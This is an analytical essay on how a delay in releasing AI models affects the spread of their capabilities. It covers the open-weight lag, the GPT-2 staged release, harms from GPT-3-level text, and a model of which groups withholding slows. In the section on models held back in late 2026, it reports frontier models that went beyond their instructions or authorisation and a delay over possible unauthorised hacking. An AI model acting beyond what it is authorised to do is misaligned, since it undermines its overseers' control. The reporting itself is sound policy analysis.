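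Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* roughly estimates that new obstacles could widen the gap between open-weight models and the frontier to nine months. In September 2026, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had estimated the gap at three to six months. After that estimate, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies, Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation, and Z.ai reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips. Taken at face value, the new restrictions would add three to six months to the gap.

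That estimate should be heavily discounted, because American developers were improving quickly at the same time, which widens the gap whether or not anybody restricts their rivals. Raschka's December figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro was also 93 days, far short of a nine-month gap. But Moonshot may have finished most of that model's training before the new rules took effect, so later models will be a better test.

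The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at hacking. A model trained on a hosted model's answers learns little about subjects on which the hosted model refuses to answer, so safeguards on closed models could hold back copies in the dangerous areas. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit GLM-5.2, which by CAISI's measurements was four months behind the frontier on hacking and six months behind on other subjects.

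### The models held back in late 2026

In September 2026 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on sale by the end of November for $20 a month. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review in his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz found the new model brilliant at hard problems but bad at working out what the user wanted, and complained that it often went beyond its instructions. One reviewer's impressions can't settle whether OpenAI fixed the fault it had found in GPT-6.1, but they are a reason not to assume that the extra weeks were enough.

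*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic announced a six-week delay to the public release of its newest model. The company also limited its own employees' use of the model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave as reasons that criminals might misuse the model and that the model might take unauthorised actions, such as hacking. The classifiers that screen for misuse were not yet good enough for a model that capable. Amodei said the delay could run longer if the company was not satisfied by January.

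OpenAI was worried about how its model behaved, and Anthropic wanted time to improve its safeguards. Neither company gave the time others would need to catch up as its reason. Anthropic's delay could therefore do good even if it slowed no rival, because later users of the hosted model will face better screening. But the delay gives hospitals and power companies time to prepare for an open-weight equivalent only if it also postpones that equivalent.

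Whether holding back a closed model also slows its followers depends on how they work. Suppose a closed model would have come out on 1 December and an open-weight match on 1 March, but the developer delays the closed model by six weeks, to 12 January. If the followers have their own methods, the delay doesn't slow them. They still finish on 1 March, and the measured gap shrinks from three months to seven weeks. If they need the closed model's answers to train on, the delay pushes their finish back to 12 April, and the measured gap stays at three months.

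Let $c$ be the share of a delay $D$ that passes through to the followers, so that spread comes $cD$ later. In the simple model of harm, a six-week delay with $c = 1$ would cut total harm by about 6% if defences improve at $k = 0.5$, and by about 21% if $k = 2$. With $c = 0.5$, it would cut harm by about 3% and 11% respectively. All four figures assume that defenders are already at work and know enough about the unreleased model to prepare for it.

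Holding back one model also leaves other companies free to release theirs. Zvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were level on one widely used index at comparable settings, so a customer or a copier who couldn't get one company's newest model could turn to a near equivalent from another. Amodei wants to slow the whole field, either by limiting the computing power that goes into AI research or by forbidding companies to train and deploy new models until they have matching safeguards. He prefers the second option because it rewards companies for making their models safer, and he suggested that Congress let a federal centre decide when a pause is needed. Anthropic also plans to try waiting two weeks before it uses a new frontier model to train later ones. But Johnson reports that Amodei does not intend to hold back alone while competitors overtake him.

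Slowing the frontier gives defenders extra time at a different stage than slowing copying does. If American companies stopped advancing the frontier for a year, Z.ai and Moonshot could still catch up with the models already on sale, and those capabilities would spread at nearly the same date as before. The next set of capabilities, which is still unknown, would arrive later. Defenders would therefore get extra time before anyone had demonstrated the threat, when it is hardest to persuade people to pay for defenses. Restrictions that slow copying give defenders time after the demonstration, when they know what they are preparing for.

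### Whether to lengthen the gap

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, want to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors indefinitely. Their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, as Toner summarises it, relies on three measures: governments would track advanced chips, developers would secure the weights of dangerous models, and technical safeguards would stop those models from helping with attacks. The argument is that some group will eventually attempt an attack with an engineered disease, and a single such attack might kill millions of people.

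Toner accepts almost all of that case but rejects the remedy. She separates policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. Governments can keep track of the few companies that can afford the largest computing clusters. But a terrorist needs only a model good enough to help make smallpox, and because the cost of reaching that level is falling, Toner doubts that anyone can keep such models scarce for good.

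A defender of non-proliferation can answer that a restriction doesn't have to last forever to be worthwhile. Toner largely agrees, and says that many people who talk about non-proliferation admit, when she presses them, that they want open releases to come a year or two later so that defenders can prepare. The dispute is then mostly about what happens after the delay. A year or two is also several times longer than the gaps that Epoch AI and AISI measured in 2026. Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, that critical infrastructure may be too hard to overhaul, and that several threats may arrive at once. Her strategy fails in those cases, and its critics can fairly ask why anyone should give up stronger controls for it.

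Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, put still more weight on preparation. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that non-proliferation relies on a single barrier, which one cheaper training method could break. To enforce it, governments would have to license models and restrict open weights, and each new technology would bring demands for more such powers. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather strengthen society's defences wherever an attack might come from, with rewards for people who report software flaws, security tests for schools and hospitals, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

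Their main precedent is software that searches automatically for flaws. For years such tools have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders gained more than attackers, partly because they had fuller access to the systems they were testing. The comparison is imperfect because an attacker must also write an exploit for the flaw. That still took an expert, which limited the damage from the earlier tools, but Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits.

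Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that restricting access may be useful in the short run, and that the US government has done little of the resilience work they recommend, which needs money from Congress and cooperation between many agencies. If that work never starts, society gets neither restriction nor resilience. They answer that restriction without preparation only makes the damage worse when the restriction fails.

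Judging by the Kimi K3 results, the leading open-weight model was still a poor substitute for a frontier model in the most serious kind of attack. Some commentators nonetheless thought by mid-2026 that it was too late to restrict anything. A month before those results, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had made it pointless to fight over access to Anthropic's Mythos.

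The US government has used export controls more than any other restriction. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that they can work only at the right points, because a developer loses control of its weights once it publishes them. His opening example is an attempt to control hosted access. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for all its customers, including defenders.

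Chip controls act before a rival has trained its model. Toner thinks they are useless for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement but much more realistic for limiting who can build a world-class cluster. Chinese developers are responding by trying to do without American hardware, and DeepSeek is already moving its software to Huawei's chips. If the controls hold, they delay the next open-weight model, but they can't take back GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 from people who have already downloaded them.

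## What happened once GPT-2 and GPT-3 became commonplace

Models like Kimi K3 are too new for anyone to know how their spread will affect society. GPT-2 and GPT-3 have been commonplace for years, and OpenAI recorded its fears when it first restricted them, so those fears can be compared with what followed.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue almost any opening with a few coherent paragraphs. However, it needed several tries to produce a good sample and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists four possible misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse or fake posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or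 money).

The company therefore released only a small version, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the full model's weights, training code and data. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim as buying time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

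In May OpenAI decided on a staged release, in which it would publish larger versions one at a time and check for problems after each.

| 2019 | Largest version OpenAI had released | What others did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | |
| May | 355 million | Hugging Face and the team behind Grover withheld their largest models |
| August | 774 million | Two students at Brown University released a full-sized copy |
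| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | |

Synced (2019) reported the last stage on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement.

For the first six months, other groups mostly followed OpenAI in withholding full-sized models. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-sized model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, covers one replication in Munich and another at Brown.

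The Brown students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, ended the arrangement in late August by releasing the weights of their copy of GPT-2. They were master's students who had never built a language model before. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues explain that they adapted the code of Grover, a fake-news generator built for research on defences, and barely changed its settings. Google donated the computing, which was worth about $50,000. The copy predicted text about as well as the original on most of the datasets they tested. They argued that secrecy protected nobody because so many people could do the same, and that defenders needed such models to study.

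The 264-day figure therefore overstates the delay, because the public had a good substitute after about 190 days. Withholding OpenAI's own weights for another ten weeks achieved little. OpenAI acknowledged in November that others had released larger models since August, but said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

This kind of delay lasts only until one capable group disagrees with it, and a leak can end it sooner. Stability AI planned to offer Stable Diffusion as a hosted model before publishing the weights, but according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), somebody leaked them after 12 days.

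### What OpenAI and its partners did with the time

OpenAI gave four research groups early access to the full GPT-2 model. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed articles it generated. A person first picked the better articles from a larger number, as a propagandist would. In one group of readers, 72% found these articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. In a later survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version. The small difference between the two largest models made OpenAI more willing to release the full one.

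Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and it produced propaganda for all four ideologies. This showed that extremists could use the model, but not that any had. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect GPT-2's text after someone had retrained the model on a particular subject.

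OpenAI also built its own detector, which recognised about 95% of the full model's output. OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Such high accuracy was necessary because in 2019 people still wrote nearly everything a detector would check. Suppose a machine wrote 10,000 out of a million articles and the detector classifies both kinds correctly 95% of the time. It would catch 9,500 machine-written articles but also flag 49,500 human ones, so only 16% of the flagged articles would be machine-written. With 99.9% accuracy, 91% would be.

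A newspaper or social network that wanted to filter out GPT-2's text in November 2019 therefore had no reliable way to do it. The nine-month delay had produced useful research, but very little protection was in use. This is unsurprising, since *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* notes that research on social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. The digital-rights group EFF had also criticised OpenAI in February for hinting at dangers without evidence, which left outsiders with little to prepare for.

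OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but it had found no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. This is decent evidence that small-time criminals weren't rushing to use the model. It is much weaker evidence about state agencies, which wouldn't discuss their plans on a public forum. For most of the period, the evidence also concerns only the smaller versions of GPT-2. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more reliable.

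Hobbyists can now afford to train a model that matches GPT-2. Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, as saying that training GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000 and that matching it cost $73 in January 2026, which means the cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year. By March, *nanochat*, Karpathy's free training program, could do it in two hours for $48, or for about $15 on spare machines that the cloud company can take back at short notice. These recent costs are for matching GPT-2's average score on 22 tests. At that rate of decline, the cost would have reached $1,000 in about 2023, so hobbyists would have had GPT-2 by then even if everyone who had already trained one had kept it secret.

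### How GPT-3's abilities became ordinary

GPT-2 became commonplace when OpenAI and the Brown students released its weights. The rough copies of GPT-3 that appeared in 2022, OPT-175B and BLOOM, were far too large to run on a home computer, so most people got that level of ability through a product. In November 2022 OpenAI opened ChatGPT, a free website where anyone could talk to a somewhat better model, GPT-3.5. According to Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), around half of American adults now use AI chatbots, and 24% use them every day.

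The price companies paid to build on such models also fell sharply. For each date, Epoch AI recorded the cheapest model that scored at least as high as GPT-3.5 (64.8%) on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects.

| Date | Model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | $20.00 |
| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI) | $2.00 |
| November 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, newer version | $0.75 |
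| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | $0.13 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B (Meta, open-weight) | $0.10 |
| October 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B (Google) | $0.07 |

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025) gives about 18 months for this 286-fold price drop, but the dates are 23 months apart, so the price fell roughly 19-fold a year. OpenAI made the first tenfold cut itself, in just over three months. Closed hosted models had lowered the price about 150-fold before an open-weight model first held the record low.

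Open-weight models mattered more at the slightly lower level of the original GPT-3. OpenAI's models brought the price at that level down from $60 in November 2021 to $2 in March 2023, and Meta's Llama 2 then became the cheapest option in July 2023 at $0.56. Competition from open-weight models may also have pushed companies to lower the prices of their closed models, but a list of prices can't show whether it did.

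Small models eventually let people run the capability themselves. According to Stanford HAI, the smallest model to score over 60% on MMLU in 2022 had 540 billion parameters. By 2024, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini did it with 3.8 billion, few enough to run on an ordinary laptop. Unmonitored use at roughly GPT-3's level therefore became easy for everyone in about 2023 or 2024, a year or more after OpenAI had offered the public something better for free.

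### Political disinformation

OpenAI warned in 2019 that models like GPT-2 would make fake content and disinformation campaigns cheaper. Propagandists started using language models, but mostly later and better ones. In *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), OpenAI reported that it had shut down five secret campaigns, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that used its models to write comments and articles, translate text or fix code. None appeared to have gained a meaningfully larger audience by using the models.

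A likely explanation is that writing had never been the hard part of a campaign. A campaign also needs accounts that look real and readers who pay attention, and a language model supplies only the text. The Cornell experiment measured whether people believed an article that a researcher showed them, not how many would have come across it on their own.

OpenAI was judging the harm done with its own product, and its finding covers only the campaigns it caught. The finding also can't measure slow effects, such as people coming to distrust everything they read. OpenAI could find these campaigns and close their accounts because the campaigns used a hosted model.

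Some propagandists have since moved beyond AI companies' control. Recorded Future, a security company, reported in *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) that a Russian network of fake news sites had stopped relying on Western companies' hosted models and was running its own uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3. Delaying the release of open weights would have hindered this network, at least for a while. Nobody has measured how many more people the network persuaded by running its own model.

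### Phishing and fraud

Language models can write good phishing messages. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent emails to 101 volunteers. About 12% of those who received a generic scam email clicked the link, compared with 54% of those who received an email that an AI system had tailored to them after researching them online. Emails by human experts also had a 54% click rate. The experiment used 2024 models, which were much better than GPT-3, so its results don't show what GPT-3 could have done.

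Crime statistics show no obvious jump. Losses reported in the FBI's annual *Internet Crime Report* grew about 43% a year before ChatGPT, from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and about 27% a year in the two years after it, reaching $16.6 billion in 2024. Phishing complaints fell from about 300,000 in 2022 to 193,000 in 2024.

These numbers don't rule out a large effect. Losses might have grown even more slowly without language models, and a convincing scam may go unreported because the victim never notices. The totals also include investment scams, in which the criminal may spend weeks winning someone's trust, and the FBI doesn't record which software wrote the messages. Still, the figures count against the idea that easily generated text set off a sudden wave of fraud.

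Cost may explain some of this. Generating a million different 500-word emails, at about 670 tokens each, would have cost $13,000 at November 2022 prices and $47 at October 2024 prices. But even the earlier price was only 1.3 cents an email, so someone who could steal hundreds of dollars from each victim had little reason to wait for it to fall. Working email accounts, ways past spam filters and people to move the stolen money were probably scarcer than the text.

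### Spam and machine-written web pages

For spam, the forecast was right about how much text AI would write. In *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), the security company Barracuda, working with researchers at Columbia University, estimated that language models wrote 51% of the spam it detected in April 2025. This share doesn't show that people received more spam or fell for it more often. Spammers who used to write their own messages may have started using chatbots instead.

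Researchers have much more data about web pages. Pew ran a detector on almost half a million English pages from a public web archive. In July 2026 it found clear signs of AI authorship in 10% of the pages, and in over a third of those published since ChatGPT's launch. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used the same detector but corrected for the detector's error rate and the make-up of the sample. It estimated that about a quarter of pages had AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

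Graphite, a marketing company, looked only at new articles. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), it found that 36% of them were written mainly by AI a year after ChatGPT's launch and 48% after two years, and that the share had stayed near half since early 2025. Readers may see a different mix, because search engines and chatbots select what to show them. *RAG Collapse* (2026) classified 42.7% of the pages that ChatGPT cited in June 2026 as AI-generated.

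| Pages counted | Estimated share written or edited by AI |
|---|---|
| All English pages, July 2026 (Pew Research Center) | 10% |
| English pages published since ChatGPT (Pew Research Center) | over a third |
| All crawlable pages, August 2026 (*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*) | about a quarter |
| New articles since early 2025 (Axios) | about half |
| Pages ChatGPT cited, June 2026 (*RAG Collapse*) | 42.7% |

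The estimates disagree partly because some samples include pages older than chatbots, which lowers the share of AI writing they find. All the estimates are far below the forecast that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, which Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) traces to a 2022 report by Europol, the EU's police agency.

It is unclear whether AI's share of web content has stopped growing. Graphite found a plateau, while *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found that the share was climbing faster each year. Both could be right, because even if AI's share of new articles is constant, its share of all pages can still rise as new pages replace old ones. If the plateau is real, price no longer limits machine-written articles, since models kept getting cheaper after early 2025.

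These numbers don't measure harm, because a plumber's website tidied up by a chatbot counts the same as a fake news site. Pew found that AI text was most common on .com sites, at about twice the rate of .org sites and ten times the rate of .edu and .gov sites, which suggests that much of it is commercial.

In Pew's data, the detector flagged 1.09% of .com pages in January 2021, 1.04% that July, 1.08% in January 2022 and 1.07% that July. Most of those pages were probably human writing that the detector misjudged. During that period anyone could download GPT-2, and from November 2021 developers could sign up for hosted GPT-3 without joining a waiting list. Machine-written text became much more common only after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which offered a good model on a website that required no technical skill. The flagged share rose to 1.63% in January 2023, 2.76% in July 2023 and 9.35% in January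 2026.

A detector built to recognise recent chatbots may miss GPT-2's clumsier prose, so there may have been more machine-written text in 2021 than Pew detected. The undercount would have to be very large to change the conclusion.

### Cheating at school and university

OpenAI's 2019 announcement of GPT-2 did not mention students, but its 2020 GPT-3 paper listed fraudulent academic essays among the likely misuses. In a 2024 Pew survey, 26% of American teenagers said they had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, double the 13% of a year earlier. Many of those uses were legitimate, such as having a topic explained.

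It is harder to establish whether more students cheat. Lee, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating in the age of generative AI*, compared surveys of American high-school students from before and after ChatGPT's launch. In both periods, around 60% to 70% admitted to some recent cheating, with no clear rise. The surveys covered a few schools in the technology's first months and relied on students to report their cheating honestly. Cheating could also get worse without the number of cheaters rising. A student who used to copy a friend's homework and now has a chatbot write every essay still counts as one cheater, but may learn much less.

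The copying of GPT-3 had almost nothing to do with the harm from student cheating, however large that harm is. Students used ChatGPT, which OpenAI hosted, and monitoring helped little because a cheating student's essay question looks the same as a curious student's. Schools would have avoided the disruption of 2023 only if OpenAI had launched ChatGPT later or made it refuse to write essays.

### If copying had taken three months or five years

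If somebody had released a full-sized copy of GPT-2 in May 2019 instead of August, OpenAI's partners would have had three months less before the full model was public, but their work produced no defence that depended on that time. The four harms would probably have been much the same. If copying had taken five years, GPT-2 would have become public in February 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT, and hardly anyone would have wanted it by then.

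The two cases differ more for GPT-3. An open-weight equivalent in August 2020 would have arrived just before an American presidential election and 27 months before ChatGPT. Running it would have required expensive but not unaffordable hardware. Cottier's estimate for running BLOOM in 2022 works out at about $1.20 per million tokens, compared with the $20 to $60 that OpenAI charged for GPT-3 around that time. The cost would have been higher on the older chips of 2020. A well-organised spammer or a state propaganda office could have saved a lot of money and avoided OpenAI's monitoring.

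Of these harms, quick copying would therefore most plausibly have increased spam and propaganda. The increase might have been modest, since people did little with GPT-2 when it was free, but GPT-3 wrote much better. Fraud would perhaps have changed a little, for the same reasons. Cheating would hardly have changed, because few students would have rented the hardware to run the model just to write an essay.

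If nobody had released an equivalent until May 2025, ChatGPT would still have launched in November 2022. Schools would have faced the same problem on the same day, and marketers would have filled the web with the same articles. The delay would have had a narrow benefit, because a network like CopyCop would have had to use hosted models for longer, and a company hosting them could have found it and shut it down.

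This assumes that only open-weight models came late. If no other company had built even a closed rival for five years, OpenAI would have faced less pressure to cut its prices, and Google's and Anthropic's cheaper models would not have existed. Machine-written text might then have spread more slowly. The effect is hard to guess, because OpenAI made its tenfold price cut before any rival appeared in Epoch AI's record.

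The small model of harm included no harm before the date $T$ when a capability escapes its developer's control. That is wrong for cheating and most machine-written web pages, where the harm began when the developer itself opened the capability to the public. Postponing $T$ does not reduce that harm. $T$ does matter for disinformation, but the yearly harm $h$ seems to have been small. For these two separate reasons, a longer delay would have achieved little, though perhaps neither would apply to a stronger AI model.

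Two releases are too few to show that warnings about AI are overblown, though people sometimes cite GPT-2 as proof. Even if every new capability had a 30% chance of causing serious harm, two in a row would cause none about half the time. GPT-2 and GPT-3 are also similar models. Both could write passable text but were unreliable at anything that takes many correct steps. Fake text does damage only when many people read it and act on it, whereas a single successful attack on a hospital's computers can do great damage. The best open-weight models of 2026 can already carry out some long attacks from start to finish in simulation.

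How the models spread is a better guide to the effect of delay than how much harm they did. The Brown students needed six months, borrowed code and donated computing to undo OpenAI's restriction, and none of that depended on GPT-2 being weak. The staged release gave defenders nine months of warning, but they still had no reliable detector at the end. The same nine months would have left the public just as unprotected against a more dangerous model.

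## Which attackers and defenders a restriction slows

A restriction delays only people who lack a substitute. Withholding the full GPT-2 didn't slow the groups that had already trained their own copies, but it did slow anyone who couldn't train one, such as a newspaper that wanted to test whether its editors could spot machine-written articles. If most of the people delayed are defenders, the restriction can help attackers.

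The simple model of harm assumed that a frontier model reaches everyone on the same date. Commey's preprint *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (July 2026, since revised) gives each group its own date.

### How much a release adds to each group

If a developer keeps a model's weights private, a state agency might steal them, train a copy on the model's answers, buy access through a middleman, build its own equivalent or download a foreign one. A small water company that wants to check its computers for flaws has few of these options. Commey represents a group's options by a single rate, $\lambda$, at which it obtains a substitute. The mean waiting time is $1/\lambda$, so a group with a rate of 2 a year waits six months on average, and one with a rate of 0.5 a year waits two years. The chance that a group is still waiting after $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$.

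Let $q$ be how useful the capability is to the group. If the developer releases the weights, the group has $q$ at once. If not, it has $q$ at time $t$ only if it has found a substitute by then, so its expected capability is $q(1-e^{-\lambda t})$. The difference is what the release adds:

$$q - q(1-e^{-\lambda t}) = q\,e^{-\lambda t}.$$

Two of Commey's examples point in opposite directions. Both look one year ahead, and the table sets $q = 1$ for everyone.

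| Case | Group | Rate per year | Mean wait | Added by release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow adversary | Sophisticated adversary | 0.2 | 5 years | 0.819 |
| | Defenders | 1.5 | 8 months | 0.223 |
| Fast adversary | Sophisticated adversary | 2 | 6 months | 0.135 |
| | Defenders | 0.5 | 2 years | 0.607 |

If the adversary is slow, release helps it about 3.7 times as much as it helps the defenders, who would soon have a substitute anyway. Withholding the model then mainly limits the adversary, as supporters of withholding hope. If the adversary is fast, release helps the defenders about 4.5 times as much as it helps the adversary, so withholding mostly keeps the model from the defenders.

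But a model may help one side more than the other. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue that attacking often takes less planning and coordination than defending, since an attacker can exploit one existing weakness while a defender has to protect a whole system. In Commey's version of the fast-adversary case, the model is five times as useful to the adversary. Release then adds 0.677 to the adversary and 0.607 to the defenders, which reverses the result.

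That reversal depends on looking one year ahead. With the same numbers, release helps the adversary more for about the first 13 months and the defenders more after that, because the adversary would probably have found a substitute by then. Anyone who uses the formula has to decide which date matters. The early months matter more if an attacker needs only a week to do permanent damage.

The formula also treats the two groups' waits as independent. Commey acknowledges that this leaves out events that affect both groups at once, and such events were common in 2026. When Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June, for example, attackers and defenders could download them on the same day. If both sides are mainly waiting for the next open-weight model, recently a wait of some months, their rates are almost the same and a restriction gives neither side much of a head start. The advantage then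 goes to whoever starts using the model effectively first. Commey tested this by adding a delay between release and effective use, and found that immediate release did better than giving selected defenders the model first only if defenders in general got it working before sophisticated adversaries did.

### When broad release is better than control

For the case where harm is proportional to capability, Commey derives a threshold for how quickly an adversary must be able to find a substitute before the developer does better by releasing the weights. The notation here differs slightly from Commey's to make the threshold easier to follow.

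Let $A$ be the total harm a sophisticated adversary would do if it had the model from the first day. Later harm counts for less than immediate harm, at a discount rate of $\rho$ a year. If the developer keeps control, the adversary has to wait for a substitute, and its total harm falls to $A\lambda/(\lambda+\rho)$. Release therefore adds $A\rho/(\lambda+\rho)$ of harm from this adversary. Let $G$ be the net value of everything else that release changes. Better-equipped defenders and other benefits raise $G$, while opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses lower it. Release is better when $G$ is larger than the harm it adds, which happens when the adversary's rate is above

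$$\lambda^* = \rho\,\frac{A-G}{G}.$$

Commey's illustrative baseline uses a discount rate $\rho$ of 0.35. At that rate, if $A$ is 100 and $G$ is 50, the threshold is 0.35 a year, and release is better if the adversary would catch up in under about 2.9 years on average. If $G$ is 20, the threshold rises to 1.4 a year, and release is better only if the adversary would catch up in under nine months on average.

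Sometimes there is no threshold. If $G$ is negative, because release would bring much opportunistic misuse or permanent damage, control is better however quickly the adversary finds a substitute. If $G$ is greater than $A$, release is better even if the adversary would never find one.

If China or Russia already has a model as good as the one being withheld, release adds no harm from that state, which has an infinitely high rate in the formula. People often conclude that withholding the model is pointless, but the developer still has to ask whether $G$ is positive. Commey works through this case and finds that control takes tools away from domestic defenders without taking anything from the state. Control can still be right if it prevents enough harm by other people.

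The threshold also assumes that the adversary's rate can rise while the defenders' rate stays the same. Theft by a spy agency fits that assumption, but a new open-weight model speeds up both sides. Defenders who can download a substitute gain less from the release of the original, so $G$ shrinks too. A short gap between open-weight and closed models is therefore weaker evidence for release than the formula alone implies.

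### Commey's simulation

Commey then compared four policies on a computer, using a more realistic formula for harm. If $\Delta$ is the adversary's lead in capability over the defenders, the harm per year is

$$h(\Delta) = \frac{\kappa}{\gamma}\ln\left(1+e^{\gamma\Delta}\right),$$

where $\kappa$ sets the scale and $\gamma$ sets how sharply the curve bends. With Commey's baseline values of 1 and 1.6, yearly harm is 0.43 when the two sides are level. It rises by 0.68 if the adversary pulls one unit ahead and falls by 0.32 if the defenders do. Losing ground thus costs society more than gaining the same amount of ground saves.

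The program tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, including both groups' rates, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the benefits of open release. For each combination it recorded which policy gave the best overall result.

| Policy | Who gets the model | Best in |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | Everyone, with built-in refusals that a skilled user can remove | 43.6% of settings |
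| Defender-first window | Selected defenders for up to two years, then everyone | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | Only people the developer admits, permanently | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Everyone, with few built-in refusals | 6.8% |

These percentages are shares of the input combinations the program tried, not probabilities, because Commey chose the range for each input and did not estimate any of them from data. Safeguarded open weights won in 43.6% of those combinations. With narrower ranges, controlled access won in 7.7% of combinations. With wider ranges, it won in 32.3% and safeguarded open weights won in 33.4%.

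Some of the assumptions favour open release. In all 2,048 settings of the main set, it brings some benefit apart from security, such as cheaper or more private use. Controlled access won 31.5% of the time in the quarter of settings where those benefits were smallest, compared with 6.5% where they were largest. The overall ranking is therefore weak evidence for anyone who thinks the benefits of open weights are slight.

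The results depended much more on the amount of opportunistic misuse than on how quickly adversaries found substitutes relative to defenders. Controlled access won in 2.5% of settings when opportunistic misuse was lowest and in 38.2% when it was highest. It won in 25.3% of settings when adversaries were slowest to find substitutes, relative to defenders, and in 12.9% when they were fastest. On these assumptions, it is more useful for a developer to know how many casual criminals would use its model than how soon a spy agency could copy it.

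Safeguards that a skilled user can remove were also worth having in most settings. Commey's baseline assumes they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make defenders 13% less effective. Sophisticated adversaries remove them, but many other people don't know how or don't bother. Where there was very little opportunistic misuse, the safeguards deterred almost nobody but still made defenders less effective.

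The defender-first window did best at the baseline values, with an optimal length of 1.72 years. Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation, partly because it is so close to the two-year maximum the program allowed. The window's value depends on whether the chosen defenders can install protection before adversaries catch up. Commey gives a separate formula for this.

### Risk beyond existing substitutes

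Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made a similar argument earlier, without putting dates on it, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They define marginal risk as the extra risk that an open model creates beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already allow. An open model that explains how a virus spreads adds little risk if an encyclopedia explains it equally well.

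"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" proposes six steps for judging marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add. The steps are to identify who would misuse the model and how, establish how much of that harm already happens, identify existing defences, look for evidence that open models make the harm worse, ask how easily new defences could respond, and state what remains uncertain. The paper checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. The six studies' conclusions could still be right, but none had established on its own that open models increased the danger.

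Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases and reached different answers. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically, partly because nobody had shown that criminals were succeeding with open models. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the same software as a precedent against non-proliferation. Kapoor and colleagues said their judgement assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that improving models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. By 2026 leading models could write working exploits, so the low rating from February 2024 cannot be assumed to still hold. The paper also treated writing malware as a separate threat that needed its own analysis.

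They judged that open image models added considerable risk of fake sexual images of real people. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, and a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 by 2020. Open models made it much easier for unskilled users to produce images of a particular person, and many ran on an ordinary laptop or phone. In Commey's terms, unskilled users had a very low rate of finding a substitute, so release gave them nearly the whole capability at once, while skilled forgers gained much less.

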